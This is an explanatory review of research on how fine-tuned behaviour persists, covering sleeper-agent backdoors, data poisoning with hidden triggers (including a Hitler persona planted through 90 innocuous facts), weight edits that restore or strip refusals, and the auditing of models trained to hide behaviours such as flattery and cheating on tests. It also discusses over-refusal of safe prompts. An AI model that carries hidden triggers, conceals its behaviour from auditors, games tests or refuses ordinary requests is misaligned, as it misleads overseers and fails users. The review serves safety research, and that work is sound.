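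Hubinger and colleagues reported that the backdoor lasted better in larger models and in models trained with reasoning, even when the reasoning was later stripped from the training replies. Neither pattern has held up well. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two Llama models, points out that the original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful replies and one on replies in the style of a pirate. Neither training set included the trigger. In the table, Adam and SOAP are two methods of turning gradients into parameter changes, and "with reasoning" means that the normal replies came from a model that had reasoned first.

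| How the backdoor was planted | After helpful replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, with reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication's most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and was trained without reasoning, the reverse of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. The two studies may not be fully comparable, because the replication used models that had already had safety training, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* Hubinger and colleagues began with one trained only to be helpful. Training on ordinary helpful replies easily removed backdoors that other groups had planted in open models. The replication concludes that durable backdoors are probably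 harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

Removal was also less complete than the table suggests. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the training on helpful replies and returned later in the same training, and the researchers could not identify why. A developer who tested for the behaviour between those points would have thought it was gone. The models also lost some of their other abilities in the pirate training.

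Other studies of planted behaviour have had similarly mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning of tool-using models erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others in place. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted during pretraining could survive clean post-training, and that it persisted more strongly in larger models.

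### Good behaviour that lasted, and some that didn't

Safe behaviour can also prove durable. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help deleting some files to free as much space as possible, and a safe agent should avoid deleting important ones. Four open models did badly on safety despite their developers' safety training, mostly because they acted before finding out enough. Plaut used preference training to make them safer and then more preference training to make them more helpful, and measured

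persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

Plaut found an average persistence of 84%, which is what the formula would give if the three scores, in order of first appearance, were 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0. The second round of training penalised large departures from the safety-trained model, which probably helped the behaviour persist. Plaut also suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap in such tasks, since an agent that checks the facts first can do well on both. He presents the result as adding to the findings on chat models, not contradicting them.

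de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found much less persistence. They took a Qwen3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave better in scenarios that tempt a model into serious self-interested misconduct. They then trained it further on generic questions with answers that Qwen3 had written itself. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement, even though its score on difficult science questions had recovered. A version that had also been through midtraining lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

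Neither study provides evidence that a larger update makes behaviour last longer. Plaut's safety training used rank-16 adapters, and rank 64 gave roughly the same results. De la Fuente and Conmy found that behaviour trained with LoRA survived about as well as behaviour trained into all the parameters, though they call this evidence suggestive. A small update can evidently last, so the liability argument needs more than an update's size to show that it is fragile.

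### Why some behaviours fade and others stay

The findings on elasticity and sleeper agents conflict only if all fine-tuned behaviour must fade at a similar rate. The strongest results on rebound come from later training that directly opposes the earlier training, using unsafe replies to the same kind of request. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the later training never included the trigger, so no example taught the model how to respond to it.

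The mathematics in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* allows for both outcomes. A training example affects the model's behaviour on another prompt in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇z(x) · ∇z(x′),

where ∇z(x) lists how the model's score for a token on prompt x would change with each parameter. If training on one prompt adjusts the same parameters that matter for another, K is large. Take a model with only two parameters. If the gradients are (3, 1) for an ordinary question and (2, 1) for a harmful request, K is 7, and training on the question also changes the reply to the harmful request. If the gradient for a prompt with the trigger is (−1, 3), K is 0 and the planted behaviour stays as it was.

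Refusal is also a conditional behaviour: a safety-trained model answers normally unless a request is harmful. But harmful requests look much like harmless ones, and both kinds of reply depend heavily on their first words, so harmless training can easily disturb refusals. An odd string in the prompt has far less in common with ordinary text, which may be why pirate training worked where training on helpful replies failed. The replication suggests that the pirate speech spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the hostile sentence, while training on ordinary replies created no pressure to change the model's response to the trigger.

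Similarity doesn't explain everything. In the replication, planting the backdoor for longer generally made it more durable, while Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost their safety faster. This difference could also be due to whether the later training directly opposes the behaviour, but no experiment here varied that while holding the behaviour and the model fixed. Similarity also doesn't explain why backdoors sometimes return spontaneously.

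A behaviour that fades from a model's replies can still leave a trace in its parameters. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until their scores were back near the starting level, and then trained them on the original behaviour again. Models relearned it faster when the first round had been longer. This held for safe replies, film reviews and emergent misalignment, where a few steps of bad training brought back misbehaviour that harmless data had removed. Ji and colleagues measured elasticity in models' behaviour, so their results do not show that the parameters also return to their earlier state.

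### Easy to correct, easy to corrupt

In these accounts, whether a behaviour survives further training depends on factors such as the amount and variety of the training data and the similarity between old and new prompts, not on whether the behaviour is good. If a developer mistakenly trains a model to withhold safe dosage information from nurses, a method that makes refusals last will also preserve that mistake.

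This gives developers a reason to want shallow safety training. They are unlikely to specify good behaviour correctly at first, and they will discover some errors only after people have used the model. They should therefore prefer changes they can reverse while they are unsure whether they have trained in the right behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also want safety behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. They want refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components as well, but none of the training methods they tested achieved both goals while preserving general ability.

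Evidence on rebound supports the objection that a model which is easy to correct is also easy to corrupt. Safe models became unsafe after a little unsafe training, and a little harmless training was enough for misaligned models to recover. A company can correct its model and still prevent others from corrupting it by controlling who may train it, but only if it keeps the weights private.

Even if good and bad behaviours are equally easy to train away, an attacker has one advantage. Someone who wants to corrupt a model needs only examples of the behaviour they want, while a developer has to notice a fault before correcting it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, and easy retraining is little help if nobody knows there is anything to fix. Hubinger and colleagues had hidden faults of this kind in mind.

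Traces left by earlier training further weaken the correctability argument, because retraining may hide a mistake without erasing it, and the model may then relearn it quickly. Removing a separate adapter avoids this problem because it restores the model's earlier parameters exactly. The argument is therefore more convincing for changes that developers store separately than for changes that are merely fragile.

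Ideally, safe behaviour would survive unrelated training but yield to deliberate correction. Both may be possible together, since Plaut's agents kept most of their safety when trained for a different goal, and the models of Ji and colleagues changed quickly when trained for the opposite goal. But these were different models and tasks. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested both kinds of later training on the same models and found that more varied safe replies slowed the loss of safety under both. The added variety therefore protected safe behaviour from accidental loss but also made it harder to reverse on purpose.

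## Restoring refusal with small weight edits

Further training can make a model refuse less often, and developers would normally have to train it again to restore its refusals. Several groups have instead calculated a change to the weights directly from the model's activations on a small set of sample requests. These edits often restore refusal with little loss of the model's other abilities. But most of the tests measured how often models refuse, so it is unclear whether the models have become any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

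### A push in one direction

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) describe Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which starts from the refusal direction. To find this direction, they ran each model on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and calculated a candidate at each layer from the difference in average activations. They kept the candidate that produced the most refusals of harmful requests in a separate set, provided that the KL divergence on harmless instructions was at most 0.1. The vector ŝ is this direction scaled to length one.

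They then edit every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ.

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. The added term has the form of a rank-one LoRA adapter but requires no training. A developer can undo the edit exactly by subtracting that term, whereas how easily developers can correct trained refusals may depend on the training method.

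If W has rows (1, 0) and (3, 2), then w̄ is (2, 1). With ŝ = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, the edit changes the first row of W to (1.2, 0.1). For the input (1, 1), the output moves from (1, 5) to (1.3, 5). The push of 0.3 is α times 3, the average of the two numbers in the original output. The push is α times this average for every input, so the formula doesn't make it stronger for harmful requests. If the average is negative, the push points away from refusal.

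The method worked well on plain requests. The table gives percentages before and after the edit for eight of the thirteen models in the main tests. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The Dolphin models are versions of Llama and Qwen that their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 46.3 → 46.4 |
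| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Dolphin Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 → 86.0 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 64.7 |
| Dolphin Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 59.0 → 58.9 |

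The edits had the largest side effects on the smallest models. The Qwen model with half a billion parameters went from refusing 1.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.6%, and its score on a reading test fell by 4.4 points.

The Dolphin models refused too rarely to give a clear refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore added an instruction to refuse harmful requests when measuring the models' activations, and removed it after making the edit. When they measured activations without the instruction, the edit left three of the four Dolphin models refusing less often than before.

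A single pair of requests was enough for the edit to raise refusals in Qwen2.5 3B from 89.8% to 99.1%. Editing only the layer that supplied the direction helped modestly. Editing more layers helped more, but the benefit levelled off once the edit covered about 30% to 40% of them.

On Llama 2, ROSI was much better at preventing a loss of refusals than at repairing one, though repair may be what developers most want it for. LoRA training on the harmless Dolly data lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while applying it before the training kept the rate at 98.6%.

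### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A later method handles repair better, perhaps because it takes the direction from the model as it was before the damage. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, worked with versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, edits at most two matrices in a single layer:

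W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

If h is the matrix's usual output, the edit adds α(r · Πh) times r, where r is the original assistant's refusal direction and Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. With α at 0.07, the push along r is 0.7 for a harmful request where r · Πh is 10, and 0.07 for a harmless one where it is 1. Unlike ROSI, the method can therefore push harder on harmful requests.

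The change to each matrix has rank one, but the filter is less narrow than "low-rank" suggests, keeping between 2,096 and 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions for the Llama models. Much of the selectivity seems to come from the choice of direction r. A preliminary test on the medical Llama model left out the filter. Before any edit, attacks that add optimised text to a request succeeded 31% of the time. Injecting the original assistant's direction cut this to 4%, while injecting the fine-tuned model's own direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%.

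The complete method cut the rate of harmful answers from a finance-tuned Gemma 2 to 0% on plain requests, down from 21%, and to 7.0% on finance-related requests, down from 71.8%. It helped Llama 2 less. Attacks with optimised text still succeeded 43% of the time against the Llama 2 law model, down from 66%, and two other kinds of attack worked just as often as before against the Llama 2 finance model.

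The main drawback was that the finance version of Gemma fell from 91% to 86% on a reading test. With SPECTRA, false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the same five models, Chhabra and colleagues found average increases of 7.5 points for ROSI and 20.1 for Steer2Edit, another computed edit. However, they had tuned SPECTRA for each model, and the comparison doesn't cover how many harmful requests each method stopped, so it doesn't establish which method best balances refusing harmful requests with answering ordinary ones.

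In the medical Llama model, the edited layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it had in the original assistant. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights; earlier layers were sending it a weaker signal. The edit compensates for the weaker signal without reversing what fine-tuning did, which matters to anyone who hopes a small repair will leave a model they understand.

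Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, make a broader repair to models trained on news classification, question topics or medical dialogue. For each edited matrix they calculate, in essence,

W′ = W_task + α P (W_safe − W_unsafe).

The bracket is the difference between the original assistant and a copy that has lost its refusals. P keeps only the directions that matter most when the assistant refuses. The number of directions kept varies by matrix, and the cutoff is based on a measure of how much information they carry. Suppose four directions account for 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the activity. By this measure, they contribute about 29%, 38%, 24% and 9% of the information, so a 90% threshold would keep the first three.

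Zhou and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the task data, which removed most of their models' refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 trained to sort questions by topic refused 4% before the repair and all of them afterwards. Its sorting accuracy went from 63% to 64%. An older method that adds the safety difference without the projection left accuracy at 25% and refusals at 33%. In the medical model, a score for similarity to reference answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

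This edit changes matrices throughout the model, so it is far larger than a change to one or two matrices. It also requires training to first produce the unsafe copy, which is a hazard if it leaks.

Repairs of this kind do not always carry over to other models or other damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that writing the original refusal direction back into the activations of a damaged Llama 3.1 model restored little refusal. Deleting the two strongest directions of the fine-tuning update worked better, restoring refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, while deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%. But those models had been fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter on the attention matrices for only three passes through the data. After eight passes, the same repair restored refusal in Llama 3.1 to only 35%. A developer repairing someone else's model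 may not know how it was fine-tuned.

### Carrying refusals into other languages

Models often refuse a request in English and answer it in a language with less safety training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to make harmful requests in other languages produce the activations that they produce in English. They first look for "safety neurons", whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests, and edit only the weights that feed into them. The edit ΔW minimises

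‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

X_low holds the inputs to these neurons for harmful requests in the other languages, and D is the gap between the resulting activations and the English ones. The first term closes the gap. The second penalises any effect on harmless requests, whose inputs are in X_safe, and the third keeps the edit small. Even with a limit on the rank of ΔW, an exact solution can be found in one calculation.

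A rank of 4 was enough to cut the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's average attack success rate over eight languages from 28.3% to 15.4%, and a rank of 512 did no better, at 16.2%. The benefit varied by language. At rank 32, this model's unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests in each language fell from 149 to 81 in Japanese and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. The larger Qwen2.5 7B improved in all eight languages but still gave 60 unsafe answers in Bengali, down from 98.

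Scores for mathematics and general knowledge mostly changed little, though a few fell by two points or more. The results depended heavily on the sample data. When Liang and colleagues left out one of the two sets of examples they normally use, the 1-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 18.6% to 0.1% and attacks succeeded 68.6% of the time. The edit therefore needs careful testing, even though it takes only one calculation.

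### The same rank, computed or trained

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a computed edit with training. Training a rank-one LoRA adapter on refusals had almost no effect on safety, which seems at odds with the earlier evidence on tiny adapters. Training every parameter on the same data made models refuse more often, but they also refused harmless requests and lost much of their usefulness, especially Mistral 7B.

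Their computed edit gives each attention head, and each neuron in the other half of a layer, its own change:

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ.

The direction v̂ separates the model's refusals from its helpful answers at that point in the network. The vector k̂ᵢ is chosen so that the change is largest on inputs where the component already affects that direction most. The strength λᵢ depends on gᵢ, which measures how closely the component's average output lines up with v̂:

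λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a)).

The settings ρ and a control the size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. If ρ is 0.5 and a is 0.8, a component with gᵢ = 0.5 gets an edit strength of 1, one with −0.5 gets −1, and one with 0.3 gets no edit. When the edit targeted safety, most of the changes fell on a small number of attention heads.

Under two kinds of automated attack, Llama 2 refused 49.9% of harmful requests on average before the edit and 88.2% after it. Its average score in arithmetic, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Abu Shairah and colleagues reported a much smaller drop for ROSI, though on different tests.

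Rank-one LoRA's limited capacity, which Sun and colleagues blame for its weak result, can't be the whole explanation. All the attention heads in a layer share the same v̂, so their separate changes add up to a single rank-one change to the layer's attention output matrix. The neurons' changes likewise add up to a rank-one change to their output matrix. The LoRA adapter covered both matrices and several others, so it could have represented the computed edit exactly, but training didn't produce that edit.

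The training data are a more likely explanation. The adapter learned to imitate the model's own refusals of plain harmful requests, which the model already tended to produce. If a model gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, perfect training can reduce the loss on that word by only 0.01, so the adapter has little to learn from. A computed edit doesn't have this limit, because its strength can be set directly. Sun and colleagues tried many settings and kept those that did best on a validation set, so they could keep strengthening the push after imitation training would have had almost nothing left to correct. The learning rate may also matter, as it did for Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one adapter.

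The over-refusal after full fine-tuning probably has a similar cause. The training set contained refusals but no helpful answers to harmless requests, so a model could do well on it by refusing everything. The computed edit used both kinds of reply. The methods therefore differed in how they used the data as well as in how they changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that trained rank-one adapters are too weak for safety, especially since such an adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

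### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

A model could refuse more of the harmful requests it receives because it recognises them better or because it has become more inclined to refuse in general. For example, a model might refuse whenever its internal estimate of harm exceeds 10. A disguised request for a weapon scores 8, a chemistry student's question about toxic fumes scores 7.5, and a request for a cake recipe scores 1. Adding 3 to every score makes the model refuse both the weapon request and the student's question, but it still helps with the cake. If a test checked for wrongful refusals using only requests like the cake recipe, the model's judgement would appear to have improved.

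ROSI's test of harmless compliance is of this kind, since it used 512 ordinary instructions. Its results on the Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 also suggest that the edit increased the model's readiness to refuse more than its ability to recognize harmful requests. The edited model refused every plain harmful request, but 82.8% of the disguised requests in one collection still succeeded, down from 94.0%. Models with ordinary safety training improved more on the same collection. For Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of these requests fell from 90.7% to 36.7%, but a lower threshold for refusal could also explain that drop.

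Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, with about 1,000 safe prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones. Llama 2 wrongly refused 60.1% of them before any edit. This rose to about 66% at a Steer2Edit setting that greatly increased the model's resistance to attack. Adding a refusal direction to the activations while the model runs caused a similar rate of false refusals, but the model's refusal rate on attacks was 28 percentage points lower than with Steer2Edit. The edit is therefore more selective than steering the activations, but a model that refuses about two thirds of these safe prompts does not judge harm well.

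The multilingual edit comes closest to improving the model's recognition of harmful requests, because it changes how the model represents them in Bengali or Japanese as well as how strongly it tends to refuse. But neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested for over-refusal. The high task scores in *LSSF* only rule out blanket refusal.

The same compactness lets people weaken refusal. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that this is also true of a model with 320 billion parameters. Their edits lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven tests, with no detected loss of ability. However, some refusals concerning violence, sexual content and hate survived every edit they tried.

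Among the groups that computed edits to strengthen refusal, only Sun and colleagues also tried to change other behaviour. Using a direction for truthfulness, they raised the share of questions on which Llama 3 8B preferred a true answer to a plausible false one from 40.3% to 53.1%, and the model also improved on a second test of false statements. Using another direction, they cut the average length of a Qwen3 model's reasoning on competition mathematics from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Each behaviour needed its own edit, so these results don't show that strengthening refusal makes a model more honest. Shortening the reasoning also required changes to many neurons across many layers, whereas changing a few attention heads was enough to strengthen refusal. Other good behaviour, such as checking before deleting a user's files, may depend on too much of the model for such a small edit to work, and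 none of these groups tested it.

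## Detecting what a fine-tune did from inside the model

If training changes a model only slightly, comparing the model before and after ought to reveal what the training did. An auditor who has both versions can easily detect a change in the weights by subtracting one from the other. Describing how that change affects the model's behaviour is much harder, and verifying that it does nothing else is harder still. Since 2025 researchers have become fairly good at describing the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They have not shown that small updates are easier to interpret than large ones, and none of their methods can verify that the rest of a model's behaviour stayed the same.

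### Reading a fine-tune from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. Both versions read the opening words of 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five positions j, the researchers take the activations halfway through the network and compute

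δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the differences on three passages are (0.6, 0.3), (0.5, −0.4) and (0.7, 0.1). Their average is (0.6, 0). The second number rose on two passages and fell on the other, so its changes cancel out. The first rose by a similar amount whatever the text was about, which is the kind of constant shift the method is designed to find.

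The next step translates δ into words. The logit lens, the simpler of two techniques, passes δ straight to the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token. Patchscope gave better results. It uses a prompt that repeats words in pairs ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, Patchscope replaces the model's activation with a scaled copy of δ, and the model then tends to name a word that fits it. A second language model chooses the scale that gives the most coherent list of words, so some of the coherence comes from this selection. But the models' ordinary average activations produced far fewer words related to the training than δ did.

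Finally, the researchers add a scaled copy of δ to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests. They use the largest scale that keeps the answers coherent. This exaggerates the shift, and the model starts to write text that resembles its fine-tuning data.

One example used Google's Gemma 3 1B, trained on 40,000 invented documents with false baking tips, such as heating the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. The most likely word from Patchscope was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. The Korean word for "you" came second at 0.40, so the list also contained noise. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote the heading "Science in a Glass" and then a method for baking cakes.

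An auditing agent with these readings concluded that the training had consisted of technical cooking instruction full of scientific terms. It scored 3 out of 5, which required identifying the exact topic and describing at least one of the planted facts in general terms. An auditor with that description would know to ask the model about cakes, but would still need to check its advice against a baking reference to discover that it was wrong.

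### Thirty-three models with known training

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six came from research on emergent misalignment and had been trained on bad advice. Another six had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

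The auditing agent was GPT-5. It could query both versions of each model a limited number of times, and a second language model graded GPT-5's description of the training.

| What the agent had | Named the broad goal (grade 2 or more) | Gave substantial detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

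The agent with readings and five questions was more than twice as good at naming the broad goal as the agent that could only chat. It was about 30 times as good on details, mainly because the agent without readings almost never got them. With a weaker agent, the gap on the broad goal was even wider, at 97% with readings against 12% without, so much of the success evidently came from the readings.

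Naming the broad goal was an easy test to pass. For a model trained on dangerous medical advice, an agent could pass by mentioning medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the readings, the agent reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on bad advice.

### Narrow data, not a small update

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they ran both versions of a model on the same text and undid the shift along δ:

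h′ = h_tuned − δ × (δ · (h_tuned − h_original)) / |δ|².

If δ is (2, 0), the tuned activation is (3, 2) and the original is (1, 5), then h′ is (1, 2), so the first number returns to its original value and the second keeps its tuned one. Replacing activations this way made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift is overfitting, but it did not help Gemma do so.

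Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten invented documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, the one-to-ten mix made the trace undetectable, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned.

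The size of the update mattered much less. Most of the 33 models had LoRA adapters, so the researchers retrained three models on three of the false facts, allowing all parameters to change. The trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA. The larger change was therefore at least as easy to read in this test, contrary to the argument that shallow training is an asset because developers can inspect a small change more easily.

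A weaker trace didn't always mean milder behaviour. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data weakened the trace, but the models remained misaligned. Misalignment depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing.

Minder and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to ordinary chat training. They compared three base models with the assistants developers had made from them and found no clear trace of the training except a few Chinese phrases in Qwen3, such as "under the circumstances". They could not judge the relevance of these phrases without the training data. They did find a faint trace in models adapted to interpret food images, medical scans or satellite pictures.

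Safety training is usually a small part of such a mixture, as in Olmo 3, so this method would probably reveal little about it. A separate safety adapter trained only on refusals might be much easier to read, but such training can cause over-refusal, as full fine-tuning did in *Steer2Edit*. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests should reduce over-refusal, but would probably also weaken the trace.

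### Other places to look

Mixing in ordinary text may hide a trace without removing it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a group that includes Minder, compared the two versions' output scores instead of their activations. For each token v after a text x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = score_tuned(v | x) − score_original(v | x).

Another method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at every position in a collection of ordinary text, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on documents about cakes might raise the score of "cake" slightly in thousands of places where it would never write the word. This method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary passages for each training document, and it also improved the auditing agent's grades at every mixture.

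The method can also pick up incidental features of the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, Kocher and colleagues automatically sorted the words into groups. One group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. In models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

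A third approach is to read the weights directly. A rank-one adapter has a single direction to examine for each matrix, and for larger updates auditors can calculate the few strongest directions. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) estimated how each direction would affect the final output after passing through the later layers, and listed the words it favours. Of the several methods they tested on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, the best one listed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

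This is a good result for describing what a fine-tune did, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would detect the change. The researchers already knew which word to look for, and an auditor would have to pick it out of many lists. Each of their methods also failed on some backdoors, particularly those designed to avoid detection.

For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in these harmless models, which casts doubt on earlier successes. For example, one method had ranked the trigger highly only because the model had learned to recognize it during training. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can't distinguish a backdoor from harmless training on similar text.

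The comparison tools can create false differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that learns features from two models at once and marks some as belonging to only one of them. When researchers changed how they trained the tool, it found no such features in their experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a more careful procedure that adapts a sparse autoencoder in stages, to the new data and the new model separately. The procedure attributes a feature to fine-tuning only if the feature first appears when the new model reads the new data.

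Auditors can also use the weight difference as an alarm, without translating it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that flags any prompt whose activations line up unusually well with the strongest directions of the update. On models with backdoors planted through LoRA adapters or tampered reinforcement learning, it stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones. Although this is the best case, it is the strongest evidence here that a weight update can help with detection. Because the alarm works only when someone uses the trigger, auditors can use it to protect a model in use but not to certify one beforehand.

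### Models trained to deny what they do

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models that conceal their behaviour when an auditor asks about it. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model with a rank-64 adapter, using either sample conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

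An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The table shows its average success with ordinary chat and with some of the tools the researchers added. In rows two to four, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
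| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general automated safety audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most useful tools therefore worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On other models, they barely changed success or slightly lowered it. None of these tools compared the model with its original version, so the results aren't direct evidence against the methods of Minder, Kocher or Petrowitsch and their colleagues.

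Although all the behaviours came from adapters of the same rank, how researchers trained a model strongly affected what an auditor could find, as in the mixing experiments. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training.

Even a correct reading sometimes didn't help the agent. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. But with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Supplying the first words of the model's replies worked better, with success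 in 15 of 16 runs.

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a normal model. Human auditors have struggled to tell the two kinds of model apart. In 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model they knew was under investigation. But in another exercise that year, which Kocher and colleagues summarise, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. Two were, and the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

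### Ninety harmless facts

A developer who can't tell from a model's internals what a fine-tune did could check the training data instead. An experiment from Owain Evans's research group, Truthful AI, shows how this can fail. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about one person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner. The answers all matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but none named him, and the researchers kept politics out of the data. They added 3,000 ordinary examples, so the facts made up only about 3% of the total.

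The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which became a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. They report that, with this instruction, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions used to study emergent misalignment. Without the instruction, it behaved normally.

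In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans explained that each fact fits many people, but together they fit only one, whom the model learned about in pretraining. A filter that checks one example at a time would find nothing to remove. A person who read all ninety might well guess who they describe, but the group got a similar effect with US presidents, including some who appear much less often in pretraining data.

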